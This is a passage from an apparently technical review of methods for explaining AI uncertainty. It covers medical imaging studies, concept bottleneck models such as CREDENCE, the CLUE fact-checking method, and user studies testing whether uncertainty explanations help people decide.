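Different methods can also give clinicians conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). The participants looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, they saw the three main factors behind the alert according to two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, which the other method didn't list. For the other patient, both listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

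The disagreement didn't worry the participants much, as long as the alert was right. Most said an alert would prompt them to review the patient, and some pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same decision. They preferred explanations that matched their own thinking, and one senior doctor favoured a method because it "fits with my ground truth". Six of the 14 wanted the software to show how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased.

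All the alerts in the interviews were correct, but a clinician on a ward doesn't know that when an alert appears. The decision was also simple, since going to see the patient is sensible whichever vital sign caused the alert. A disagreement is harder to ignore when one uncertainty map suggests repeating the scan and another suggests repeating the blood test. The interviews also recorded what clinicians said they would do, which may differ from what they do on a busy shift.

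### Heat maps beside a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues measured how explanations affect diagnoses in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes how clinicians used symptoms, examination results, lab results and chest X-rays to assess hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Everyone assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The model was systematically biased for three of those six. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 226 of the 457 clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays, and the other 231 did not.

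Healthcare Dive reports the changes in accuracy from a starting point of 73.0%, which give these results:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64.0% |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and this gain was not statistically significant. At these rates, a model without heat maps would do more harm than good if it were biased for more than about one patient in five.

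According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can point to the right place and still not help the person who has to decide. A map that highlights the bones doesn't identify bone density as what changed the prediction, so a clinician has to work that out. The study is only indirect evidence about maps of uncertainty, because its maps explained predictions.

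Heat maps have added little in other work too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) later tested a different remedy on the same three causes of respiratory failure. The researchers hid predictions that might harm a clinician's decision instead of explaining them. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but clinicians made more false-negative errors. The researchers assumed they already had a way to identify the potentially harmful predictions. A hospital would need something like an uncertainty score to identify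 them, but a score such as egRUE would have let through the three wrong predictions that had low uncertainty in the blood-cell study.

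## Classifying through named concepts, each with its own uncertainty

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from named findings, or concepts, such as "bone spur", whereas a heat map only marks a place in the image. The first part of the network turns an image into a score for each concept, and the second part computes the label from these scores alone.

By 2009, researchers had built such models to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and gave it its current name. The paper's main example was knee arthritis.

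### Correcting a finding on a knee X-ray

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 records of knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded the arthritis in each on a scale from 0 to 3 and had assessed ten features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. To build the bottleneck, the researchers shrank one layer of an ordinary network to ten units and trained each unit to match one of the features. They compared three ways of training:

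- In independent training, the second part learns from the radiologists' own assessments of the features.
- In sequential training, the first part learns the features, and then the second part learns from its estimates.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and a weight determines how much the features count compared with the final grade.

The typical error was 0.42 of a grade for joint and sequential training and 0.44 for both independent training and an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 20%, and the sequential and independent models 24%.

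In return, a radiologist can correct the model. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that value, and the second part recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten estimates with the recorded assessments, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in this test, though, and someone who corrects a model at work will sometimes be wrong. Knee arthritis is also an easy case, because radiologists grade it by these same features, and few other diagnoses have such a complete list.

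An ordinary network doesn't offer the same control. Koh and colleagues tried to estimate the ten features from one after training, and the estimates were less accurate than the bottleneck's (a typical error of 0.68, against 0.53). Even with a good estimate of a feature, they would not have known how to change that feature inside the network.

But a concept's score is still a single number, so a score of 0.51 for a bone spur leaves a radiologist with the same questions as a score of 0.51 for a diagnosis.

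### An interval for each concept

CREDENCE, a method for classifying text, splits up the uncertainty of each concept. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, introduce it with a restaurant review that calls the waiter efficient and then adds "I suppose". A model might give a 60% probability that the reviewer liked the service. The model may have learned from too few hedged sentences, or the sentence may be so ambiguous that people would disagree about it. CREDENCE handles these two possibilities separately:

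1. A pre-trained language model, which stays unchanged, turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. Five small networks, called heads, each estimate the probability of every concept. The researchers give the heads different sizes and training settings so that they don't all make the same mistakes.
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form the concept's interval. The variance of the five is its epistemic uncertainty.
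4. A separate head estimates the concept's aleatoric uncertainty. It learns from texts for which human annotators disagreed about the concept or marked it "unknown".
5. A linear classifier computes the label from the average probability of each concept. It can also work out the lowest and highest scores that the intervals allow.

The invented woman with the shadow and the normal blood test illustrates the last step. Suppose a classifier uses the same evidence terms as before and gets the probability of a shadow from five heads. A second patient has an abnormal blood test and a faint mark on his scan that might be a shadow.

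| Patient | Shadow, according to five heads | Blood test | Risk from the average | Range of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shadow | 1.00 from all five | Normal | 51% | 51% |
| Doubtful shadow | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 | Abnormal | 51% | 18% to 78% |

The doctor can see that the second patient's 51% depends on the mark. If she looks at the scan and decides that the mark is a shadow, his risk becomes 87%, and otherwise it becomes 8%. She has nothing to correct for the first patient, because both findings are certain and they conflict.

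### How well the two scores work

Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on four collections of text. The table compares it with the closest alternative, an ensemble of five complete concept bottleneck models built on the same language model. Each correlation is a rank correlation, and the first figure in each cell is for CREDENCE.

| Texts | Concepts | Accuracy | Epistemic uncertainty with errors | Aleatoric uncertainty with annotators' doubt |
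|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 4 | 71.6% / 71.0% | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.36 |
| Online comments, by emotion | 28 | 48.7% / 47.9% | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Posts, by toxicity | 2 | 74.8% / 74.2% | 0.27 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.27 |
| Film reviews | 20 | 90.4% / 90.9% | 0.34 / 0.27 | No labels |

CREDENCE also had higher correlations than seven other baselines, including ordinary ensembles and networks with parts randomly switched off. But its epistemic uncertainty predicts errors only moderately well, and hardly at all for emotions.

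The correlation of 0.79 is much higher than the ensemble's 0.36 because the model learned from annotators' labels for ambiguity, which the ensemble did not have. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the head that learns from these labels, the correlation also fell to 0.36. They conclude that a model has to train on human disagreement to predict it. A substitute that does not need these labels reached 0.52.

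An "unknown" label can also reflect missing evidence rather than disagreement. Annotators marked 25% of food labels "unknown" but 76% of noise labels, presumably because most reviews never mention noise. If every annotator chooses "unknown", they agree that the evidence is missing. A doctor would want to know this, but missing evidence is a different problem from an ambiguous sentence, and the evidence may be easy to get. For example, the reviewer could say whether the restaurant was loud.

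### Automate, collect data, ask a person or abstain

CREDENCE is meant to help people decide what to do with an uncertain case. Mukherjee and colleagues sort restaurant reviews into four groups by whether each kind of uncertainty is above or below its median.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Recommended action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
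| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

It sends a person the reviews that the model classifies best, while automating a group in which more than one prediction in five is wrong. The researchers defend this by arguing that reasonable people may disagree about an ambiguous review even when the model matches the majority. That is a fair reason to involve a person in judging whether a post is toxic, but a poor one in medicine, where the tumour is malignant or benign whatever the annotators think, and a doctor's time should go to the likely mistakes.

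Using medians as cut-offs is also a problem, because half of all cases then count as "high" on each measure, however good or bad the model is. A hospital would have to set its own cut-offs based on the harm from errors. Collecting training data may improve a later model, but it doesn't help the patient waiting for a decision.

The rule would also automate the decision for the woman with the clear shadow and the normal blood test, because both of her concepts have low uncertainty. Yet her risk is 51%. A usable rule would have to use the probability of the label as well as the uncertainty of the concepts.

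Reviews that praise the food and complain about the service have the same structure, but many ended up in the group for more training data. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the heads disagree about how to combine the praise and the complaint. But the heads only estimate concepts, and a single classifier combines their estimates, so the disagreement must have arisen before the estimates were combined.

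Mukherjee and colleagues tested which concepts a person should correct first by replacing the five most uncertain ones with the recorded labels. Accuracy on restaurant reviews rose by 18.7 percentage points when they ranked concepts by aleatoric uncertainty and by 6.4 when they ranked them by epistemic uncertainty. This result is hard to accept as reported, because the reviews have only four concepts, so either ranking should have replaced all four and produced the same gain. The researchers attribute the difference to annotators disagreeing about the concepts that matter most, but the gap was even larger for the film reviews, which have no labels for disagreement. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result gives professionals little reason to prefer one order of correction over the other.

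### Checking the most useful concepts first

A dermatologist shown 38 concepts needs a way to decide which to look at. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that uses concepts one at a time. One network selects the next concept based on the answers so far, an image model gives a yes or no for it, and a classifier updates the diagnosis.

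The original method chooses concepts that are informative on average. A lymph node's appearance may be highly informative about bowel cancer, but some scans show no lymph node, and the image model still returns a yes or no. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues therefore also feed each concept's uncertainty in the current image to the network that chooses concepts. In training, they penalise this network for choosing concepts that the image model gets wrong. The process stops once the classifier's confidence is high and has stopped changing.

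On one ultrasound of a malignant breast lesion, the original method used two highly uncertain concepts early, got both wrong, and ended with "benign". The new method started with two less uncertain concepts and reached "malignant" within five steps.

The next table gives the accuracy on three of the five datasets. The last column shows an unattainable ideal in which the software uses only the concepts that the image model got right.

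| Images | Using all concepts | New method | Concepts used by new method | Only correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 81.2% | 90.4% | 23.5 of 38 | 92.3% |
| Breast ultrasound | 86.5% | 89.3% | 7.0 of 7 | 89.4% |
| Knee X-rays | 52.6% | 60.2% | 7.2 of 10 | 71.8% |

Leaving out doubtful concepts evidently helped with skin lesions and knees. For breast ultrasound, the method used nearly every concept, and the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The study didn't involve clinicians, so it doesn't show whether they would find a sequence of 23 concepts easier to follow than a list of 38.

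Nahiduzzaman and colleagues run the image model many times with random parts switched off. They add an aleatoric term, the average of *p*(1−*p*) over the runs, to an epistemic term, the variance of *p*. This sum always equals *m*(1−*m*), where *m* is the average of *p*. A concept that gets 0.5 in every run therefore has the same total, 0.25, as one that gets 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. The method ranks concepts fairly well by how likely they are to be wrong, and this ranking doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

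### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

CREDENCE's recommended actions depend on whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The most common way to separate the two is the entropy split, which treats disagreement among an ensemble's members as the epistemic part. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the split but argue that its two parts don't measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

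Suppose nothing is known about a patient, so that every risk from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. All of the uncertainty should then be epistemic, but the entropy split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the models predict a risk of 0 and the other half a risk of 1, even though all of these models agree that the outcome is certain one way or the other. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the epistemic part measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

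They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even if the outcome is partly random. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on how much the model has learned, so it can't simply be a property of the data.

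Their experiments support this. As they trained networks on more photographs, the aleatoric estimate fell, although the noise in the photographs had not changed. When they shrank images of digits to 3 × 3 pixels, an ensemble's accuracy fell sharply but its epistemic estimate stayed low. They also trained models on rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. Both estimates rose for an ensemble, but for a method that generates variations of a single trained network, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic estimate.

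The split can still work in simple cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) applies it to two overlapping clusters of points and, by carefully sampling many plausible networks, distinguishes doubt due to the overlap from doubt due to a lack of data. *probly* (2026), a software library with its own benchmark, still uses the split for ensembles of ten networks. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the split but calibrates the two parts separately.

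Harder tests have been less encouraging. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested estimates of aleatoric uncertainty against disagreement among people who had labelled the images. No method stood out, and the entropy-based estimates did poorly. One score, based on how far an image lies from the training data, did not correlate with human disagreement. According to the paper, this is a strength, because one could pair it with a separate estimate of ambiguity.

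Replacing entropy with variance solves only part of the problem. The two terms that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues add up come from *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which repeats the challenge from Wimmer and colleagues. Variance has the advantage that it doesn't change when all the models' outputs shift by the same amount. But for the model with no information, the aleatoric term is 0.167 and the epistemic term 0.083, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric, although all of it comes from ignorance.

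The objection to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't apply to CREDENCE, which keeps the two scores separate. It also takes its aleatoric score from annotators instead of averaging over the heads. Its own tests suggest that the scores respond to different things. Going from 3 heads to 15 raised the correlation of epistemic uncertainty with errors from 0.19 to 0.31 but barely changed the correlation for aleatoric uncertainty. Removing the aleatoric head changed the aleatoric correlation but had little effect on the epistemic one.

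The objection about conflict and ignorance does apply to CREDENCE. All five heads use the same language model and training texts, so they can agree on a text unlike any they were trained on. Their disagreement also depends on design choices. The average interval was 0.02 wide with five heads that had identical settings, 0.11 with the standard design and 0.20 with twenty heads. A doctor who sees a narrow interval can't tell whether the evidence is clear or the heads are just alike. The aleatoric head can also be wrong about unfamiliar texts, and it has no interval of its own.

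Part of the dispute is about definitions. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that no definition is universally accepted. They have released 13 partly artificial datasets with known correct uncertainties, so developers can check their estimates without relying on annotators.

Calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" can mislead a doctor even if the estimate is right, because it is irreducible only given the current inputs, and a new test changes the inputs. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict which patients will develop lung inflammation after radiotherapy. When they added a scan taken after treatment, epistemic uncertainty fell by about 40% and aleatoric uncertainty by 40% to 45%. Both kinds were highest for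 predictions near 0.5, so a doctor who sees a 0.51 will often find that both are high.

### What a concept's score can carry besides its name

The display of concepts is faithful only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Concept leakage occurs when a score also carries information beyond that concept, which the second part of the model uses.

Suppose a network scores every clear shadow 0.90 on images from the outpatient scanner and 0.99 on images from intensive care. A doctor would read both scores as "shadow", but the second part of the model, which predicts risk from the scores, can learn that 0.99 goes with very sick patients. If the doctor confirms an outpatient's shadow by changing 0.90 to 1, the predicted risk rises as if the patient were in intensive care, so entering a true finding makes the prediction worse.

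Replacing the scores with the correct values can reveal leakage, because this should reduce the error if the scores mean only what their names say. Koh and colleagues gave the features very little weight when jointly training one of their knee models, and correcting the features then slightly increased the error. They attribute this to scores that had drifted away from the real features. On the bird photographs, corrections also failed to help the joint model until the researchers limited its concept scores to values between 0 and 1. That limit raised the model's error without corrections from 20% to 22%. The unlimited scores may have carried extra information about the species, although Koh and colleagues suspect the error rose because the limit made training harder.

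High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. The joint bird model had the lowest concept error, 3.1%, but this figure measures only whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold, so scores of 0.90 and 0.99 count as equally correct.

Independent training is a simple remedy. The second part of the model learns from the true values of the concepts, so it can't learn to use the extra information. Models trained this way were slightly less accurate without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten knee features were correct. A stricter remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues do this, and they mention recent models that combine such answers through logical rules as a stronger safeguard. Their own method may still let a little extra information through, because the choice of the next concept depends on the uncertainties in the image,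 and the classifier could learn something from *which* concepts it receives.

CREDENCE trains its heads and its classifier together and passes on probabilities, so it is open to leakage. The toxicity results give some reason to suspect it. With only two concepts, CREDENCE was 74.8% accurate, about the same as an ordinary ensemble with no bottleneck (74.5%). The two concepts may cover nearly everything that matters, or their scores may contain more information than their names suggest. A simple way to investigate would be to round the scores to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls.

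Even without leakage, the step from the image to the concept is as opaque as in any other neural network. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one type of background in training and another in testing. The bottleneck models misidentified about 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. But they got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice as many as on the original photographs, which suggests that the background influenced even their predictions of attributes like "black wings". A radiologist can guard against this kind of mistake when the concept is a bone spur, because she can look for the spur herself, but this is harder when she can't see the concept in the image.

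## Explaining doubt in fact-checking by conflicting evidence

A fact-checker works mostly with text, so an explanation of doubt can quote the evidence instead of marking a region of an image. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren et al., 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that produces a short text on which pieces of evidence agree or conflict and how they affect a language model's certainty. Earlier fact-checking software gave reasons for a verdict of true or false, or attached a number such as "73% confident", neither of which helps a fact-checker decide what to verify next.

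### From entropy to a paragraph

CLUE starts with a claim and two passages of evidence. The language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is neutral. In the first stage, CLUE takes the model's probability for each verdict and computes their entropy, which can reach 1.58 bits with three verdicts, compared with 1 bit for two.

Even with three verdicts, entropy can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. Suppose a model gives one claim probabilities of 0.51 for "supports", 0.47 for "refutes" and 0.02 for "neutral", and another claim 0.51, 0.02 and 0.47 in the same order. The first looks like a conflict and the second like a lack of evidence, but both have an entropy of 1.12 bits.

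The second stage looks for the passages behind the doubt. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. CLUE uses them as follows:

1. It picks the head in the model's last layer that matters most for the verdict.
2. It takes two texts at a time (the claim and a passage, or the two passages) and averages the attention between each word in one text and each word in the other, in both directions.
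3. A clustering algorithm groups words with strong links. Neighbouring words in a group form a span, and each span in one text is paired with a span in the other. The average attention between them is the pair's importance.
4. A second language model, GPT-4o, labels each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".

In the third stage, the original model receives the three most important pairs with their labels and produces its verdict and the explanation. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that steers the model's attention while it writes. This version cuts the weight of every word outside the chosen spans to a hundredth in 100 attention heads, before rescaling. They chose the heads by switching off each one in turn and measuring how much the entropy changed.

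### A windmill at 31%

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used CLUE to write explanations for a user study. One was about the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever generating the energy it took to build. The first passage debunks a meme that attributed this view to a professor. It adds that a badly placed windmill may never pay back its energy, while a well-placed one could do so in three years or less. The second passage calls the claim inaccurate. The model's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty, and the explanation made three points:

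- The headline "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy" contradicts the claim, which raises certainty.
- The words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" match the claim, which lowers certainty.
- The words "expended to" match "invested in building", which also lowers certainty.

The first two quotations come from the same headline, which repeats the meme's words only to deny that the professor said them. A person would find a better reason for doubt in the first passage. The claim is only that a windmill *could* fail to generate as much energy as was used to build it, and according to the passage, a badly placed one may. The explanation omits this and doesn't mention the second passage.

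The explanation could still be faithful, because a language model might really become less certain when a passage repeats the claim's words. A developer could test this by rewording the headline and checking whether the model's certainty rises.

The 31% can't be the probability of the verdict, "false", because the largest of three probabilities is always at least a third. Warren and colleagues base their measure of uncertainty on entropy. If certainty is 100% minus the entropy as a percentage of its maximum, 31% would fit a model that gives "false" a probability of 0.72. The study's participants learned only that a low score means low confidence, so some may have concluded that the verdict was probably wrong.

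### Inserting words to test faithfulness

To test whether an explanation reflects the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues make small changes to the input and check whether the explanation mentions the ones that affect the uncertainty. Each altered version adds one random word to the claim or its evidence, either an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. They try three words at each of four randomly chosen places, which gives 12 versions. For each version, they record the absolute change in entropy and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

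A faithful explanation should mention words with large effects more often than words with small ones. The score is the correlation between the two records:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

*M*₁ is the average entropy change for words the explanations mention, *M*₀ is the average for words they leave out, *s* is the standard deviation of all the changes, and *q* is the share of words mentioned. Suppose explanations mention 20% of the inserted words, the average change is 0.12 for these words and 0.10 for the rest, and the standard deviation is 0.10. The score, which can range from −1 to 1, is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

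Sun and colleagues ran the test on three mid-sized open models, using 600 claims from each of two collections. HealthVer pairs health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking websites with evidence from around the web. For comparison, they used plain prompting, where the model has to find the important agreements and conflicts by itself.

| Claims | Model | Plain prompting | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
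|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | Qwen | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer | OLMo | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer | Gemma | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID | Qwen | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID | OLMo | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID | Gemma | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With plain prompting, explanations mentioned influential words less often than unimportant ones. CLUE reversed this in every case, but even its best score, a correlation of 0.102, is weak and accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes. If half of the inserted words were influential and explanations mentioned half of all words, they would mention about 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others.

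Four of the six scores with steering are statistically significant at the 1% level. The other two, for OLMo and Gemma on HealthVer, are not significant even at the 5% level. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat all 7,200 altered versions as independent although 12 come from each claim.

CLUE with steering scored higher in two further experiments on HealthVer, reaching 0.13 with three passages of evidence per claim and 0.18 with a model trained to reason step by step. But plain prompting also scored higher in these experiments, at 0.08 and 0.12, so CLUE's advantage was only 0.05 and 0.06.

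The test also ignores the direction of the entropy change, so an explanation gets full credit for mentioning a word that made the model more certain, even if it calls that word a source of doubt.

### How much of the evidence reaches the explanation

CLUE's explanations often omit pairs of spans they are supposed to discuss and add others. Sun and colleagues measured the share of supplied pairs that an explanation mentions (coverage) and the share of mentioned pairs that were not supplied. With steering, Qwen covered 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer and 28% on DRUID, and 53% of the pairs it mentioned on HealthVer were its own additions. OLMo did worse, covering 23% and 15%, and at least 70% of the pairs it mentioned were additions.

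These additions may be sensible observations about the evidence. But the claim that CLUE describes the model depends on the attention stage, and a pair that did not come from that stage has no such connection to the model.

The labels are also a weakness, because they record how GPT-4o relates two spans, which may differ from how the original model treated them. If the original model ignored a "not" and treated a refuting passage as support, GPT-4o could still correctly label the pair "disagree". The explanation would then describe a conflict that did not contribute to the original model's uncertainty.

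GPT-4o also mislabels some pairs. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 129 labels (86%) were correct. Of the 21 wrong labels, 13 appeared in explanations. Many mistakes came from fragments, such as "D" in place of "vitamin D". Qwen can label the pairs itself, without GPT-4o, but the best faithfulness score then falls from 0.102 to 0.076.

Attention is also an imperfect guide. A high weight between two words shows that the model drew on one while processing the other, but the verdict might have been the same without it. By the last layer, the numbers that represent a word also carry information from the rest of the text. CLUE chooses its attention head by how much that head matters to the verdict, so two passages that agree may rank highest while the conflict that raises the entropy falls outside the top three.

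Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE covers only doubt caused by conflicting evidence. A model can also be unsure because it lacks background knowledge or has insufficient evidence. In a case like the man with the blurred scan, CLUE would still supply three pairs of spans and prompt the model for an explanation based on them.

### What readers prefer

Twelve people recruited online ranked explanations that Qwen generated for 40 claims. For each claim, they saw one explanation from plain prompting and one from each version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE's explanations ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time, about twice as often as those from plain prompting.

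These figures appear to combine the two versions of CLUE. Since two of the three explanations came from CLUE, a random ranking would put one of them first about 67% of the time. The average ranks for overall quality, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, were 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE and 1.97 for plain prompting. The raters also agreed little about overall quality, scoring at most 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means full agreement. So the study gives little reason to think readers prefer CLUE, let alone by a factor of two.

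The version without steering did slightly better on overall quality but was less faithful in the automatic test. Sun and colleagues see a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. A difference of 0.02 in average rank is too small to establish a trade-off, but the idea makes sense. Steering keeps the model close to the extracted spans, and an explanation built around a span like "expended to" reads badly. Without steering, the model is freer to mention points a reader would consider important.

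A reader can't compare an explanation with the model's calculations, so a fluent paragraph about a real contradiction will seem helpful whether or not the contradiction affected the entropy. In the doctoral thesis that includes the CLUE paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore separates faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal. Sun warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's failures and give people unjustified confidence in it.

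An unfaithful explanation can still help a fact-checker by pointing out a real contradiction between two sources, which she can then look into. But she shouldn't assume that resolving it makes the model's verdict reliable, because the model's uncertainty may have had another cause.

### Do explanations of uncertainty help people decide?

Warren and colleagues tested directly whether the explanations were useful. They showed 208 people eight claims from DRUID with Qwen's verdict and certainty for each. One group also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, written with CLUE, a second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty. Everyone could click to open the two passages of evidence. Qwen was right about four claims and wrong about four, and its certainty was above 50% for two claims in each set.

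Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues had asked people whether the claim was true, but people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The final experiment therefore measured how well people judged the AI's verdicts rather than the claims.

The table counts a decision as appropriate if the participant used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one.

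| What participants saw | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Appropriate decisions | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 70% | 55% |
| Explanation of verdict | 76% | 39% | 68% | 57% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 69% | 83% |

In every group, people followed the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's verdict (*p* = .164) or on their confidence in their decisions (*p* = .652), which averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in each group. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small one remains possible.

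The evidence mattered more to participants than anything the AI produced. They reported basing their decision on it for 68% of claims, compared with 52% for the explanation and 31% for the certainty score. All but three of the 208 opened at least one passage. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants opened the evidence more often here because the text was on the same screen.

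Reading the evidence could reveal that a verdict was wrong. For example, Qwen rated the claim that *all* tea bags contain harmful microplastics as true with 73% certainty, but the first passage of evidence includes the words "not all tea bags". Since every group had access to the evidence, the study can't show how explanations would affect people without it.

Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. For example, one claim was that a scone can equal a third of a person's recommended daily calories. Qwen labelled it true with only 35% certainty, yet all three reasons in the explanation supposedly increased certainty. One was that an average scone provides a fifth of a woman's daily calories, which a reader would more likely see as a reason for doubt. Warren and colleagues had also edited incomplete explanations by hand, so the software's unedited output might have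 done worse.

The participants were not professional fact-checkers. A professional would want to know who published each passage, but Warren and colleagues deliberately withheld the names of the sources. Participants wanted this information, and some tried to guess a passage's reliability from its format or its use of statistics. CLUE doesn't assess sources, so it would label a conflict between an advertisement and a scientific journal the same way as one between two journals. Professionals may also be quicker to notice when an explanation quotes a headline out of context, but only an experiment with them could show this.

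### How finely to show uncertainty

CLUE ties doubt to particular spans of text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that more detail about uncertainty can hinder people checking a model's output. They gave 192 laypeople eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

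| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, even though the shading was supposed to mark doubt. The percentages for the whole answer and for each argument lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

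The diagram of arguments is the closest to what CLUE offers, and it made people check less. Those who saw it searched the web for an estimated 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. They also clicked on fewer links, though the size of that drop is unclear because the paper's analyses give quite different rates for the same group. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised the key information.

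The increase in agreement is weaker evidence, since it only just reached statistical significance and was one of about ten outcomes that Villavicencio and colleagues tested. The study also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the explanations differed in other ways. They took the form of a bar, a diagram and coloured text, and the percentages were the model's own estimates of its confidence, while the shading came from the probability it assigned to each word it generated. The researchers argue that in practice each level of detail needs its own method and display.

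The fact-checking experiment shows a similar drop in checking. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. Their decisions were no worse, perhaps because the explanations quoted the passages and most of these participants still opened some of the evidence. But a fact-checker who relies on an explanation instead of reading the sources depends on which passages it quotes. In the windmill case, she would not have learned that a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it.

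## Breaking a diagnosis into sub-questions with a language model

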